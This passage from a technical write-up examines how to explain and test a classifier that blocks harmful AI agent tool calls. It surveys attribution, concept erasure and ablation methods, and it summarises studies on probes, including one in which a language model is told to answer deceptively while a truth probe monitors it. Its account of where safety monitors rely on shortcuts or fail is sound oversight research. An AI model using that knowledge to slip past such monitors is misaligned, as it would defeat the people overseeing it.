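In an action classifier, the unknown concept might be a shortcut. For example, a developer could compute feature contributions for all blocked calls and find that a feature for the messaging tool's name often adds more to the margin than any feature for threats. The feature might be misnamed, and another SAE might split the contributions differently, but the developer can test whether the classifier relies on the tool's name by running it on friendly messages sent through the same tool and threats sent through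 a different one.

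## Tracing the label back to words in the action text

Reviewers of a blocked call read its text, so a list of influential directions or sparse features helps them only if it can be traced back to words. Some methods trace gradients back through the encoder. Others change the text, embed it again and measure the change in the logit margin.

### How the encoder mixes words

Let $e_s$ be the vector that all-MiniLM-L6-v2 looks up for word piece $s$, and let $h_1, \dots, h_N$ be the vectors that leave its last layer, one per piece. The embedding $x$ is their rescaled average:

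$$u = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} h_t, \qquad x = \frac{u}{\lVert u \rVert}$$

Let $g$ again be the gradient of the margin with respect to the embedding. The chain rule then gives the gradient with respect to one piece:

$$\nabla_{e_s} m = \frac{1}{N\lVert u \rVert}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\left(\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial e_s}\right)^{\!\top}(I - x x^\top)\,g$$

The factor $I - xx^\top$ removes the part of $g$ that points along the embedding, because rescaling cancels any change in length. The sum runs over all positions because attention passes information between positions in each layer, so "delete" can change the final vector of every other word. The 17th coordinate of the embedding is therefore a rescaled average of values from all positions, each of which depends on the whole text.

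In *On Identifiability in Transformers*, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) measured this mixing in the 12 layers of BERT. They computed how sensitive the vector at each position was to every word piece in the text, and expressed the sensitivity to each piece as a share of the total. A piece's median share of the vector at its own position was 30.6% after the first layer and 10.7% after the last. In the last layer, some other piece had a larger share at 30% of positions. Even so, a linear map recovered the original piece from 93% of the last-layer vectors. The final vector for "delete" probably still identifies the word, but it depends mostly on the rest of the text.

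Attention weights may be a poor guide to which words drive the label, even though they seem to show how much each word draws on the others. Brunner and colleagues prove that once a text has more tokens than an attention head has dimensions (64 in BERT), infinitely many sets of weights produce the same output. In a text classification comparison, *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025) found that scores from attention alone did notably worse than gradients, which did worse than Shapley values computed by removing words.

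### When the split over words is exact

One kind of text classifier does divide its output exactly among words. Dvořáčková, Joachimiak and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining word embeddings with perfect fidelity*, describe a method called SMER for logistic regression on averaged word vectors, which a journal published in 2025. Each word $w_j$ has a fixed vector $\tilde{w}_j$, whatever the surrounding text. For a text $A$ of $N$ words, the logit is

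$$\lambda(A) = \beta_0 + \beta^\top\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\tilde{w}_j\Big) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\big(\beta_0 + \beta^\top \tilde{w}_j\big) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\lambda(w_j)$$

A word's score $\lambda(w_j)$ is the logit that the classifier gives to a text containing only that word. If the word scores in the command "delete all backup files in the archive folder" are 9 for "delete", 6 for "backup", 1 for "all" and 0 for the other five, the text's logit is their average, 16/8 = 2, and "delete" contributes 9/8 to it.

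Deleting a word gives a different number even here, because the remaining words then count for more in the average:

$$\lambda(A) - \lambda(A \text{ without } w) = \frac{\lambda(w) - \lambda(A)}{N-1}$$

Removing "the" raises the logit from 2 to 16/7, or about 2.3, so deletion scores "the" as evidence against "harmful", while SMER scores it as neutral.

Dvořáčková and colleagues tested SMER on a classifier that predicted which COVID-19 papers would be highly cited. For each method, they removed the ten words it ranked highest overall, one at a time, and measured the area under the curve of the drop in probability. SMER scored 0.50, the better of two LIME versions 0.48, SHAP 0.33 and random removal 0. LIME came close to SMER, the exact method, without using the classifier's weights.

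The derivation depends on moving the sum outside the classifier, which an MLP head doesn't allow. Suppose a text has two words with the vectors (4, 0) and (0, 2). The toy classifier has a margin of 2 for each word alone, but a margin of 3 for their average, (2, 1). Averaging the word margins therefore gives 2 instead of 3, because the head applies different linear rules to the single words and to their average.

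The derivation also fails with a contextual encoder, because "backup" gets a different vector in "create a backup", in "delete all backup files" and on its own. Dvořáčková and colleagues note that scores from one-word texts then lose the guarantee, but suggest that they may still be useful for exploration with nonlinear classifiers.

For a single prediction, a ReLU head on an averaging encoder still allows an exact split over positions, because $g \cdot x = \frac{1}{N\lVert u \rVert}\sum_t g \cdot h_t$. Colouring each word by its term in this sum could mislead, because a high term at the position of "folder" could come from "delete". Opitz, Möller and colleagues (2025) warn in *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation*, a survey of explanations for sentence encoders, that last-layer vectors are "technically no longer bound to the input tokens".

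### Deleting words and embedding the text again

Deletion treats the encoder and head as one function. A developer removes a word, runs both networks again and records how far the margin falls. *AISA* (2026), a safety assistant for highway construction, uses probes to assign injury codes to written narratives and scores each word by how far the probability falls when it is removed. It describes these scores as purely exploratory.

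The margins below are invented to illustrate how deletion can fail. For simplicity, the classifier has only two labels.

| Text | Margin of "harmful" over "safe" | Probability of "harmful" |
|---|---|---|
| delete all backup files in the archive folder | 4.0 | 0.98 |
| all backup files in the archive folder | 3.0 | 0.95 |
| delete all files in the archive folder | 3.4 | 0.97 |
| all files in the archive folder | −1.5 | 0.18 |

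Removing both "delete" and "backup" flips the label to "safe", but neither word seems to matter when removed alone. Removing "delete" lowers the probability by 0.03, and removing "backup" lowers it by 0.01. Using the margin instead of the probability gives larger scores, 1.0 and 0.6, but these still add up to far less than the 5.5 points the two words provide together.

Delaunay (2026) gives an example in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* from a language model that rates medical emergencies. The model gave a note describing "sudden facial droop and slurred speech" a 0.987 probability of needing immediate care. Deleting any single word changed that probability by at most 0.01, and the five highest-scoring words included "glasses", "arrived" and "insistence", which have nothing to do with a stroke.

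Single-word scores cannot fully describe a rule that outputs 1 if either of two words is present, an example Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024) give in *Normalized AOPC*. When a text contains both words, removing just one leaves the output at 1, so each word's score must be 0. But removing both lowers the output to 0, so the two scores must add up to 1.

A developer can instead test pairs of words. In the example, the interaction between the two words is the margin with both, minus the margins with each one alone, plus the margin with neither, which gives 4.0 − 3.4 − 3.0 + (−1.5) = −3.9. A negative value means that the words can stand in for each other, and a positive value means that they work together. Delaunay ran this test on known pairs of trigger words, with all other words removed, and got the right sign in 98% to 100% of cases. The number of pairs grows quickly with length, from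 28 for an eight-word command to 4,950 for a 100-word call.

Deletion also creates ungrammatical text. Replacing the word with a mask symbol keeps the other words in position, but in Delaunay's tests it made the explanations less faithful, perhaps because most of the models weren't trained with the symbol. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, argue that a model's response to unfamiliar text depends partly on its random starting weights, so the scores do too. The encoder also cuts off long calls, so deleting an early word can bring a previously excluded word into the embedding.

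### LIME's linear fit

LIME removes many words at a time. In the version by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, it works on text as follows:

1. Remove random subsets of the words, and run the classifier on each shortened text.
2. Give each shortened text a weight that falls with its distance from the original.
3. Fit a linear model that predicts the classifier's output from which words are present, using only a small number of words.

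LIME's word scores are the coefficients of the linear model it fits. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020) proves that LIME works in a simple case. If a classifier only checks whether one word is present, LIME gives that word a score of 1 and every other word a score of 0.

For the backup command, fitting the four margins with equal weights gives "delete" a score of 2.95 and "backup" a score of 2.55. LIME finds both words, but their scores depend on the weights. With weights of 1 for the full text, 0.5 for each text missing one word and 0.1 for the text missing both, the scores fall to 1.78 and 1.38. The fitted line then predicts a margin of 1.1 when both words are missing, which corresponds to a "harmful" label, but the true margin is −1.5.

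Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no faithful linear model if the classifier is highly nonlinear even near the input, and suggest reporting how well the linear model fits. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) identifies random sampling as a source of uncertainty in LIME's scores. A developer can run LIME several times to see whether the top words change.

### Integrated gradients through the encoder

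Integrated gradients can be applied to the words' input vectors instead of the embedding. The baseline can then be a text of padding symbols. At each step from the baseline to the real text, the chain rule gives the gradient for every word piece. Adding up the scores of a piece's 384 numbers gives one score per piece, and adding up the scores of a word's pieces gives one score per word.

Because the margin is a single number, each step needs only one backward pass through the encoder. According to Opitz and colleagues, explaining why two embeddings are similar requires a backward pass for every coordinate of both embeddings, or 768 passes for two embeddings of 384 numbers.

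The word scores add up to the difference in margin between the text and the baseline, so they must include the 5.5 points that deletion mostly missed, but those points may fall partly or wholly on words other than "delete" and "backup". Le Bail and colleagues used gradients to find which words activated their concepts, and describe the results as noisy and often diffuse. Opitz and colleagues conclude that no method for sentence encoders is guaranteed to be faithful, and recommend treating each one as a separate piece of evidence.

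### Tests with known answers

Delaunay also tested explanations on rules with known trigger words. Models were instructed to classify a routine medical note as urgent if it contained certain code words, such as "velvet" or "cobalt". The table shows each method's precision in identifying the code words, pooled over six models and counting only cases where the model followed the rule.

| Rule | Word deletion | LIME | Shapley values over words |
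|---|---|---|---|
| One code word | 0.95–1.00 | 0.95–1.00 | 0.95–1.00 |
| Either of two code words | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.97–0.99 |
| Any of three code words | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.97–0.99 |
| Both of two code words | 0.96–0.97 | 0.96–0.97 | 0.96–0.97 |

*XAI-Units* (2025) used language models trained to respond to a trigger token and found that word deletion and Shapley values did best. Deletion's success fits the first row of the table. But an action classifier may well have interchangeable cues, because a harmful call often contains several alarming words.

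These models are language models rather than MLP heads on sentence embeddings, and the rules are simpler than any a head would learn from real calls. Results on ordinary text are less encouraging. When Delaunay fitted additive word scores to a model's answers about pairs of sentences, the median fit explained 2.8% of the weighted variance in probability and 33.3% in log-odds. Hase and colleagues tried methods including LIME and integrated gradients to find the most important words in six text datasets, and only their own search method consistently beat random search.

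Explanations that look sensible to a reviewer aren't necessarily more faithful. On one of Delaunay's models, the words that deletion ranked highest fell inside the medically relevant sentences slightly more often than the top words from LIME or Shapley values. But removing the top words from LIME or Shapley values lowered the model's probability more than removing those from deletion.

Such removal tests can compare explanation methods on one classifier, but they can't show which of two classifiers is easier to explain. Edin and colleagues calculated the best score that any ranking of words could get on short reviews. It averaged about 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another, so a score of 0.25 is close to the best possible for the first model but far below it for the second. They found 11 published studies that had compared models without correcting for this difference.

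### What a highlighted word can mean

Word scores can expose shortcuts. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell messages about Christianity from messages about atheism, and it was right on 94% of held-out messages. LIME showed that one prediction relied on "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism. Similarly, a high score for "kill" in a call that stops a frozen program would show a reviewer why the classifier raised a false alarm.

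But a high score for "delete" doesn't show which property of the word influenced the label through the embedding. The classifier could be responding to the topic of file management, the blunt tone of a command or the intent to destroy data, since any of these would give the word a high score. Separating them requires rewriting the call to change one property at a time.

The chain rule can narrow the possibilities by splitting a word's score among directions in the embedding. If the directions $v_i$ have length 1, are perpendicular and span the space, then $g = \sum_i (g \cdot v_i)\,v_i$. Putting each term into the chain rule separately gives a score for every pair of word and direction. *A Monosemantic Attribution Framework for Stable Interpretability in Clinical Neuroscience* (2026) describes a similar two-step calculation from sparse features back to the input. If most of the score for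 "delete" passes through a direction that also responds to "open" and "rename", the topic of file management is the more likely explanation, provided the developer has interpreted the direction correctly.

A low score is also ambiguous. Opitz and colleagues cite several studies in which text similarity models were largely insensitive to negation. If "not" scores near zero in "do not delete the backup files", the encoder may have lost the negation, or the head may not have used it. Comparing the embeddings with and without "not" helps distinguish these cases. If the embeddings are nearly identical, retraining the head is unlikely to fix the error, and the developer needs a different encoder.

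## Testing an attribution by changing the representation

A developer can test an attribution, whichever method produced it, by changing the embedding and checking how the classifier's output changes. If a hostility direction drove the "harmful" label on a threatening message, removing that direction from the embedding should change the label or at least lower the margin. Removing an unrelated component of the same size should do neither. If the classifier reads an agent's internal state, the developer can also pass the altered state back to the agent's model and see whether the agent acts differently.

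### Removing a direction

Ablating a direction $v$ of length 1 means subtracting the embedding's component along it:

$$x' = x - (v \cdot x)\,v$$

The toy classifier labels (2, 1) "harmful" with a margin of 3. Ablating the direction $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ gives (0.5, −0.5), where the margin is −1 and the label is "safe". Ablating $(1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$ gives (1.5, 1.5) and raises the margin to 4. The "harmful" label therefore depended on the embedding's component along $(1, 1)$, while the component along $(1, -1)$ lowered the margin.

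The random edits used for comparison should be as large as the edit under test. In 384 dimensions, a unit-length embedding typically has a component of only about 0.05 along a random direction. If the message's component along the hostility direction is 0.4, ablating it moves the embedding about eight times as far as ablating a random direction, and the size of the move alone might change the label. Subtracting many random vectors of length 0.4, one at a time, makes a fairer comparison.

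Zero may also be an unusual value for the component. If the component is about 0.4 in nearly every tool call's embedding, setting it to zero produces an embedding unlike that of any tool call. Replacing the component with its average over many calls avoids this problem.

A direction may have contributed to the label even if ablating it leaves the label unchanged. Either of two directions can be enough to keep the label, as with "delete" and "backup" in the command about backup files, so a developer should also ablate suspected directions together.

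### Erasing a concept's linear trace

A concept may be encoded along several directions in a representation. Amnesic probing, introduced by Elazar and colleagues in 2021, removes these directions one after another. The researcher trains a linear classifier to predict the concept, projects the classifier's weights out of the representation, and trains a new classifier on what remains. The researcher repeats this until linear classifiers can no longer predict the concept, then checks whether the model still does its original task. As Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) note in *Decodability is Not Causality*, Elazar and colleagues found that a property can be easy to predict from a model's states without mattering much to the model's task.

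LEACE (least-squares concept erasure), which Belrose and colleagues published in 2023, removes the whole linear trace in one step while changing the embeddings as little as possible on average:

$$r(x) = x - W^{+} P\, W (x - \mu), \qquad W = \big(\Sigma_{XX}^{1/2}\big)^{+}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average embedding, $\Sigma_{XX}$ is the covariance matrix of the embeddings, $\Sigma_{XZ}$ is the covariance between embeddings and concept labels, and $^{+}$ marks a pseudoinverse. $W$ rescales the embeddings so that they vary equally in all directions. $P$ projects onto the columns of $W\Sigma_{XZ}$, which are the directions that correlate with the concept after rescaling. $W^{+}$ then undoes the rescaling.

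For a yes-or-no concept and an invertible covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the formula becomes

$$r(x) = x - \frac{\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1}(x - \mu)}{\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1}\delta}\;\delta$$

where $\delta$ is the difference between the average embeddings with and without the concept. The fraction estimates how much of the concept an embedding contains, and LEACE subtracts that amount of $\delta$. Afterwards both groups have the same average embedding, so no linear classifier can achieve a lower average loss on the concept than one that ignores the embedding.

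The earlier suppressor example shows why the rescaling matters. Its coordinates are $x_1 = s + d$ and $x_2 = d$, where $s$ is how threatening a message is and $d$ is how formal it is. The best linear classifier for threat has weights (1, −1), but its pattern is (1, 0). The table compares three ways of erasing threat from two equally formal messages, assuming all averages are zero.

| Edit | Threat at (5, 3) | Harmless message at (1, 3) |
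|---|---|---|
| Project out the weights | (4, 4) | (2, 2) |
| Project out the pattern | (0, 3) | (0, 3) |
| LEACE | (3, 3) | (3, 3) |

Projecting out the weights leaves the two messages different, so a new classifier could still partly tell them apart. Projecting out the pattern makes them identical but also removes the formality from $x_1$, whereas LEACE removes only $s$.

LEACE needs a good estimate of the covariance matrix, and Agent Action Guard's 123 embeddings are too few to provide one for 384 coordinates. A developer would have to embed many more calls and mark each one for the concept.

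### What an MLP can still read

LEACE's guarantee covers only linear classifiers. Suppose calls that delete data have embeddings at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), while other calls are at (1, −1) and (−1, 1), all equally common. Both groups average (0, 0), so LEACE changes nothing. Two ReLU units are enough to separate them:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_1 - x_2) = \begin{cases} 2 & \text{if the call deletes data} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

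The coordinates have the same sign in one group and opposite signs in the other, so the information lies in how they vary together. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports that in vision models, too, the covariance can still contain information about the concept after projection or LEACE, and that a quadratic classifier recovers it.

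If an MLP head predicts the same label after a concept is linearly erased from the embedding, the head may not use the concept, or it may use a nonlinear encoding of it. A developer can check by training a new MLP to predict the concept from the erased embeddings. If the new MLP succeeds, the erasure was incomplete, and the unchanged label is not evidence that the head doesn't use the concept.

### Side effects of an edit

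An edit should remove the whole property, leave everything else unchanged and stay close to the embeddings of real texts. An important feature can look irrelevant if the edit leaves part of the property in place. Damaging other properties, or creating a vector unlike the head's training inputs, can make an irrelevant feature look important.

Changing one concept without affecting others is difficult, even when editing features that each seem to represent a single concept. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) generated sentences labelled for voice, tense, sentiment and subject area, and trained several kinds of SAE on the internal states of Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. Most features predicted only one of the four concepts, which suggests that editing one feature would change only one concept.

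Mueller and colleagues then raised the feature most correlated with each concept to five times its maximum activation, and used a classifier at the model's last layer to measure the effect on every concept. The effect on the intended concept averaged only 0.25 to 0.84 times the combined effects on the others, depending on the SAE and model. The edits were therefore far from selective, although each side effect was usually smaller than the intended effect. Activations that high are unusual, so smaller edits might affect the other concepts less.

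A developer can run the same check on an action classifier. Before concluding that a "deletes data" direction drives the label, they can train separate classifiers to predict the tool's name, the tone and the topic, and see whether editing the embedding along that direction changes those predictions too.

### Changing one property of the text

Editing the text and embedding it again guarantees that the new vector is a real embedding. Each pair of texts should differ in one property, and some pairs should differ only in wording, to show how much the label varies from rewording alone.

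| Property changed | Original | Matched version |
|---|---|---|
| Effect | Delete the backup files | List the backup files |
| Alarming word | Kill the frozen program | Close the frozen program |
| Tool | Send "Happy birthday" by messaging service | Send "Happy birthday" by email |
| Wording only | Delete the backup files | Remove the backup files |

Suppose switching from the messaging service to email changes the label in 30 of 100 harmless pairs, while rewording changes it in 3. Then the tool affects the label, regardless of the attribution scores. Wang and colleagues ran this kind of test on malicious-prompt classifiers. They had GPT-4o replace "bomb" with "bread", and the classifiers still flagged the prompts as malicious.

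But swapping a word usually changes more than one thing. "List" differs from "delete" in its effect, its tone, and how often it appears in harmless calls. Using many different verbs helps because their incidental differences are less likely to point in the same direction. The average difference between the paired embeddings then gives a direction for the property, and the developer can ablate that direction in other calls.

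### The classifier's label and the model's behaviour

Agent Action Guard has its own encoder, so editing its embedding tests only what drives the classifier's label. When a probe reads an agent's internal state, the rest of the agent's model also uses that state, so editing it can change the probe's reading, the agent's behaviour, both or neither.

Tiwari and colleagues measured both effects in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a language model, using a truth probe that Bürger and colleagues developed. They gave the model factual statements on subjects such as cities, inventors and chemical elements, and told it to answer "True" or "False" deceptively. The probe is a single direction in the model's state at layer 20, just before the model answers. The probe separated true from false statements with an area under the ROC curve of 0.98.

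To compare what the probe and the model use, Tiwari and colleagues split the state into features with an SAE that has 16,384 of them. They ranked each feature $i$ in two ways:

- Probe alignment is $|w \cdot d_i|$, where $w$ is the probe's direction and $d_i$ the feature's.
- Gradient sensitivity is the average size of the change in the model's margin between "True" and "False" per unit of the feature's activation.

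The two rankings shared 12 of their top 100 features and 22 of their top 200. The overlaps expected by chance were 0.61 and 2.44 features, so the actual overlap was far above chance but still small. The rank correlation across all features was 0.10.

Tiwari and colleagues then removed sets of features from the state and let the model finish its answer:

$$h' = h - \sum_{i \in S} f_i\, d_i$$

Removing 16 features that ranked high on both lists flipped the model's answer for 13% of statements, and removing 54 flipped it for 27%. Removing equally large sets of features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6% of answers, and removing random sets flipped 1%. The model always gave a valid "True" or "False". The probe's reading shifted more when the researchers removed probe-only features (a relative 0.24) than when they removed shared ones (0.05).

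The 27% is close to the best case. The rate peaked at 31% with 96 shared features and fell to 10% with all 126, because the lowest-ranked features moved the answer in the opposite direction. When Tiwari and colleagues ranked the features on half the statements and tested them on the other half, shared features flipped 12.2% and probe-only features flipped 8.5%, a much narrower gap.

The random sets are also a weak control. Most SAE features are inactive for any given text, so removing 16 at random barely changes the state. The comparison with the probe's most aligned features is more convincing. Removing 16 of those took away 13.9% of the state's length but flipped about half as many answers as removing 16 shared features, which took away 5.7%.

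| 16 features removed | Answers flipped | Relative shift in the probe's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen by probe alignment and activation together | 17.6% | 0.399 |
| Shared by both rankings | 12.1% | 0.049 |
| Most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.164 |
| Highest gradient sensitivity | 5.4% | 0.055 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.002 |

The first row comes from a procedure that selects a few features whose contributions to the probe's reading, $f_i\,(w \cdot d_i)$, add up to nearly the whole reading. These features moved the probe most and also flipped the most answers. Ranking by alignment alone ignores whether a feature is active, so a feature can rank first without contributing anything. The study is therefore mainly evidence against ranking features by the probe's weights alone, since an attribution that also used the activations did find features that mattered to the model. Removing the probe's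 whole direction flipped 18.1% of answers, so the direction also affected behaviour.

In a test on 800 statements, removing 16 shared features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 from "False" to "True". Accuracy fell from 40% to 33%, so the edits did not make the model honest. The features seem to have made the model more likely to answer "True", whether or not that was correct.

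Tiwari and colleagues excluded a logistic regression probe from the main experiment because they could not determine which features it relied on. Its training accuracy stayed between 98% and 100% however strongly they regularised it (penalised large weights). But its 30 most important features changed almost completely between no penalty and the strongest one, with an overlap of 0.07 (shared features divided by all features on either list). An MLP probe has even more ways to fit the same labels. The study covers one model, one layer and one linear probe, so how far an MLP's features would differ from the model's is unknown.

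### Predicting a tool call before the reasoning

Three studies of tool use compare what a classifier can read from a model with what the model does. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) trained logistic regression probes to predict whether a model would call a tool. They used two models that write out their reasoning before acting, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, and two benchmarks, When2Call and BFCL. Before the models had written any reasoning, the probes achieved an area under the ROC curve above 0.95 in three of the four model-benchmark pairs and above 0.90 in all four.

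Such a prediction can be accurate just because the request makes one action likely, as Wu and colleagues' comparison with a sentence encoder suggested. To test whether the direction affects the action, Esakkiraja and colleagues averaged the early states that led to tool calls, separately averaged those that didn't, and added multiples of the difference to the model's states. The table gives the share of 100 held-out examples in which the action flipped at the strongest setting.

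| Model and benchmark | Tool calls suppressed | Tool calls induced |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58% | 79% |

A direction from an unrelated true-or-false task flipped no decisions, so the effect was specific to the tool-call direction. In one case, Qwen3-4B had correctly declined to play a song because its only tool was for setting the volume. With the tool-call direction added, its reasoning led it to set the volume to 100.

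These edits were very large, though. Adding the difference once would move the average no-tool state to the average tool state, but the strongest setting added 12 times the difference, or 30 times for GLM-Z1-9B on BFCL. The weakest setting still added 4 or 10 times the difference, and it flipped only 3% to 29% of actions. Esakkiraja and colleagues also kept adding the vector while the model read the prompt and wrote its response. The results show that the direction can influence tool use, but not that the state before the reasoning had already determined it.

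### Needing a tool and calling it

A classifier can also detect a property that the model's action doesn't reflect. Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, tested whether models call tools when they need them. They had each model answer every question ten times without tools and counted a tool as necessary if any answer was wrong. The models could later call a calculator for the 4,000 arithmetic problems and a search engine for the 817 factual questions.

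Across two Qwen3 and two Llama models, the model's action didn't match its need for a tool in 26.5% to 54.0% of arithmetic problems and 30.8% to 41.8% of factual questions. According to the reported counts, Qwen3-8B called the calculator for 76% of the problems where it needed one and 45% of those where it didn't. Llama-3.2-3B called the calculator less often when it needed one (25%) than when it didn't (31%).

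Linear probes could often predict both whether a tool was needed and whether the model would call one. In the late layers, just before the model's first output, their directions were nearly perpendicular. In most mismatched cases, the first probe correctly predicted the need, but the model acted against it. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the models usually recognise when they need a tool but fail to act on it.

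The perpendicular directions are weak evidence for this conclusion. When need and action are nearly unrelated in the data, as for Llama-3.2-3B on arithmetic, the directions that predict them tend to be unrelated too. The angle may therefore reflect the mismatch without explaining it. A probe may also predict need from cues that the model never combines for that purpose. For instance, long sums with large numbers are harder, so a linear classifier could predict need from any state that encodes the length of the problem.

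Cheng and colleagues also forced the models to call a tool when the probe predicted a need and prevented calls when it didn't. On held-out arithmetic problems, this cut Qwen3-8B's mismatches from 41.6% to 9.4%. In the other three tests, on factual questions and with Llama-3.1-8B, it cut them by 35% to 61%. The state therefore contains useful information about the need for a tool. But forcing the output bypasses the model's own decision, so we can't tell from this result whether the model uses that information.

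### Changing one verb

The cleanest of the three studies, *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, builds its direction from matched texts. Gong, Han and colleagues (2026) wrote 500 pairs of coding requests. The prompts in each pair include the same tool description and differ only in a single verb. Qwen3-8B calls a tool when asked to "write" a function and replies in text when asked to "discuss" it.

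Gong and colleagues first copied the model's state from one version of a prompt into the other, one layer and position at a time. At layer 24, copying the state at the end of the prompt was enough to produce a tool call in every held-out pair. They averaged the difference between the two versions' states at that point over 300 pairs and tested the resulting vector on the remaining 200. Unlike Esakkiraja and colleagues, they edited a single state and, in most tests, added or subtracted the vector only once.

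| Test on Qwen3-8B | Calls suppressed by subtracting | Calls induced by adding |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out coding requests | 100% | 100% |
| Web search, database and email requests | 100% | 100% |
| Long customer-service conversations | 36.7% | 70.0% |
| Requests without an action verb | 93.1% | not reported |

Gong and colleagues rescaled the vector for the web, database and email requests to match the typical difference in each domain. Random vectors of the same length changed no decisions on these requests and at most 1.5% in the long conversations. The method also worked in six other models, but less well in some. In Granite-3.3-8B, the vector changed 43.0% of decisions in the new domains and suppressed 35.5% of calls for requests without an action verb.

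The vector mostly reflects verbs such as "discuss" suppressing a tool call that the rest of the prompt had made likely, rather than verbs such as "write" prompting one. Neutral requests already led to tool calls with an average probability of 0.85, while verbs such as "discuss" lowered it to 0.004. Gong and colleagues confirmed this by switching off the five internal features that contributed most to the suppression, which raised the share of tool calls on "discuss" requests from 0% to 25.5%. A pair of texts can show that a property matters, but a neutral third version is needed to show which text in the pair causes the effect.

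Gong and colleagues also kept only the pairs where the verb changed the decision, so the pairs are not typical requests. The vector describes what drives the model, and a classifier that reads the same state might rely on something else. Applying the edit to the classifier's input would test that directly.

### Sparse features that move a robot

Robots allow a stricter test of feature names, because a name such as "arm going down" can be checked against the robot's visible movement. In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on policies that turn camera images and written instructions into arm movements. They named a feature only if one concept from a fixed list was true nearly every time the feature was active, and checked the names on new episodes. They then held individual features at a high value while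 the simulated robot ran.

For 12 of 14 movement concepts in the OpenVLA policy, holding the concept's feature at a multiple of its maximum made the arm move in the named direction in at least 92% of steps, up from at most 25%. Random directions, and other features held at the same multiple of their maximum, barely moved the arm, so the named features caused the movement as well as correlating with it.

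In another policy, π0.5, the features affected movement along the correct axis but in the wrong direction. The feature named for movement in the positive *x* direction lowered the share of such steps from 36% to 6%, compared with 48% for random features. The name still accurately described when the feature was active. Ahmed and colleagues found the same reversal for ordinary probes trained to predict the movement. So even a classifier that correctly predicts an upcoming action can give the wrong sign for the effect of an edit.

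A successful edit can also leave a feature's meaning unclear. Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, copied π0.5's internal states from one task into another. The robot repeated the first task's movements in 99.6% of 1,968 episodes, even though it saw a different scene. They argue that the policy had tied its movements to fixed positions in the workspace. A feature that seems to mean "reach for the bowl" might therefore mean "reach for the place where the bowl was during training". Only moving the bowl would distinguish the two.

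### When any network fits any explanation

Ablating directions assumes that concepts lie along straight lines in the representation, which they may not. Using a neural network to find and edit concepts that lie along curves would avoid this assumption, but Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that a sufficiently flexible method of this kind can make almost any network appear to follow any algorithm.

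Their proof concerns a test in which a researcher proposes an algorithm and looks for its intermediate steps inside a network. In one of their examples, a sentence introduces two people, one gives something to the other, and the network has to name the recipient. The proposed algorithm first finds the order of the names and then picks the right name. If part of the network's state holds the order, copying that part from another sentence should change the answer as the algorithm predicts.

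An invertible function $\phi$, called an alignment map, chooses which part of the state to copy. It rewrites the state $h$ in new coordinates, a few of which, the set $S$, should hold the order. The test replaces those with the values from the other sentence's state $h_{\text{other}}$, then converts back:

$$h' = \phi^{-1}\big(\phi(h)\ \text{with the coordinates in } S \text{ taken from } \phi(h_{\text{other}})\big)$$

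If $\phi$ is a rotation, this swaps the state's components along certain directions. The theorem allows any invertible function and makes five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as finite texts are.
- At every layer, different inputs produce different states.
- At every layer, some state leads to each possible output.
- The network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.
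- The network solves the task, so its ordinary answers match the algorithm's.

Under these assumptions, some alignment map makes every such swap produce the answer the algorithm predicts. Roughly, each state identifies its input, so a flexible enough map can compute the algorithm's answer itself and select a state that makes the network output it, even if the network doesn't contain the algorithm.

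The experiments show that training can find such maps in practice. Sutter and colleagues tested versions of the language model Pythia with 31 million to 410 million parameters. With nonlinear maps, the swaps gave the predicted answer every time in untrained models of every size, whose weights were random, but accuracy was lower in the two smallest models after full training. In the 410-million-parameter model, linear maps came close to a perfect score only after the model was fully trained. The nonlinear maps failed when the test sentences used names the maps had not been trained on, which suggests that they had partly memorised the names.

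An action classifier may violate the second assumption. The encoder all-MiniLM-L6-v2 drops text after the 256th word piece, so calls that differ only after that point get the same embedding. In the toy classifier, all points where both hidden units are off have the same hidden state. These exceptions make little difference, because a map only has to work on the calls in the test.

The theorem raises a problem for using a second nonlinear network as evidence about the head, the encoder or the agent. If an MLP probe predicts "deletes data" from an agent's state, the probe may have computed the concept from simpler information that the agent never combined. The MLP head itself isn't suspect, because its weights are fixed and whatever it computes from an embedding produces the label.

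How flexible the second network should be depends on its purpose. A developer checking that an erasure removed a concept wants the strongest classifier available, because any success shows that some of the concept remains. A simpler second network is safer for showing that a head or an agent uses a concept, and it should also work on tools and wordings absent from its training. Repeating the test on an untrained copy of the first network gives a further check, since any success there must come from the second network.

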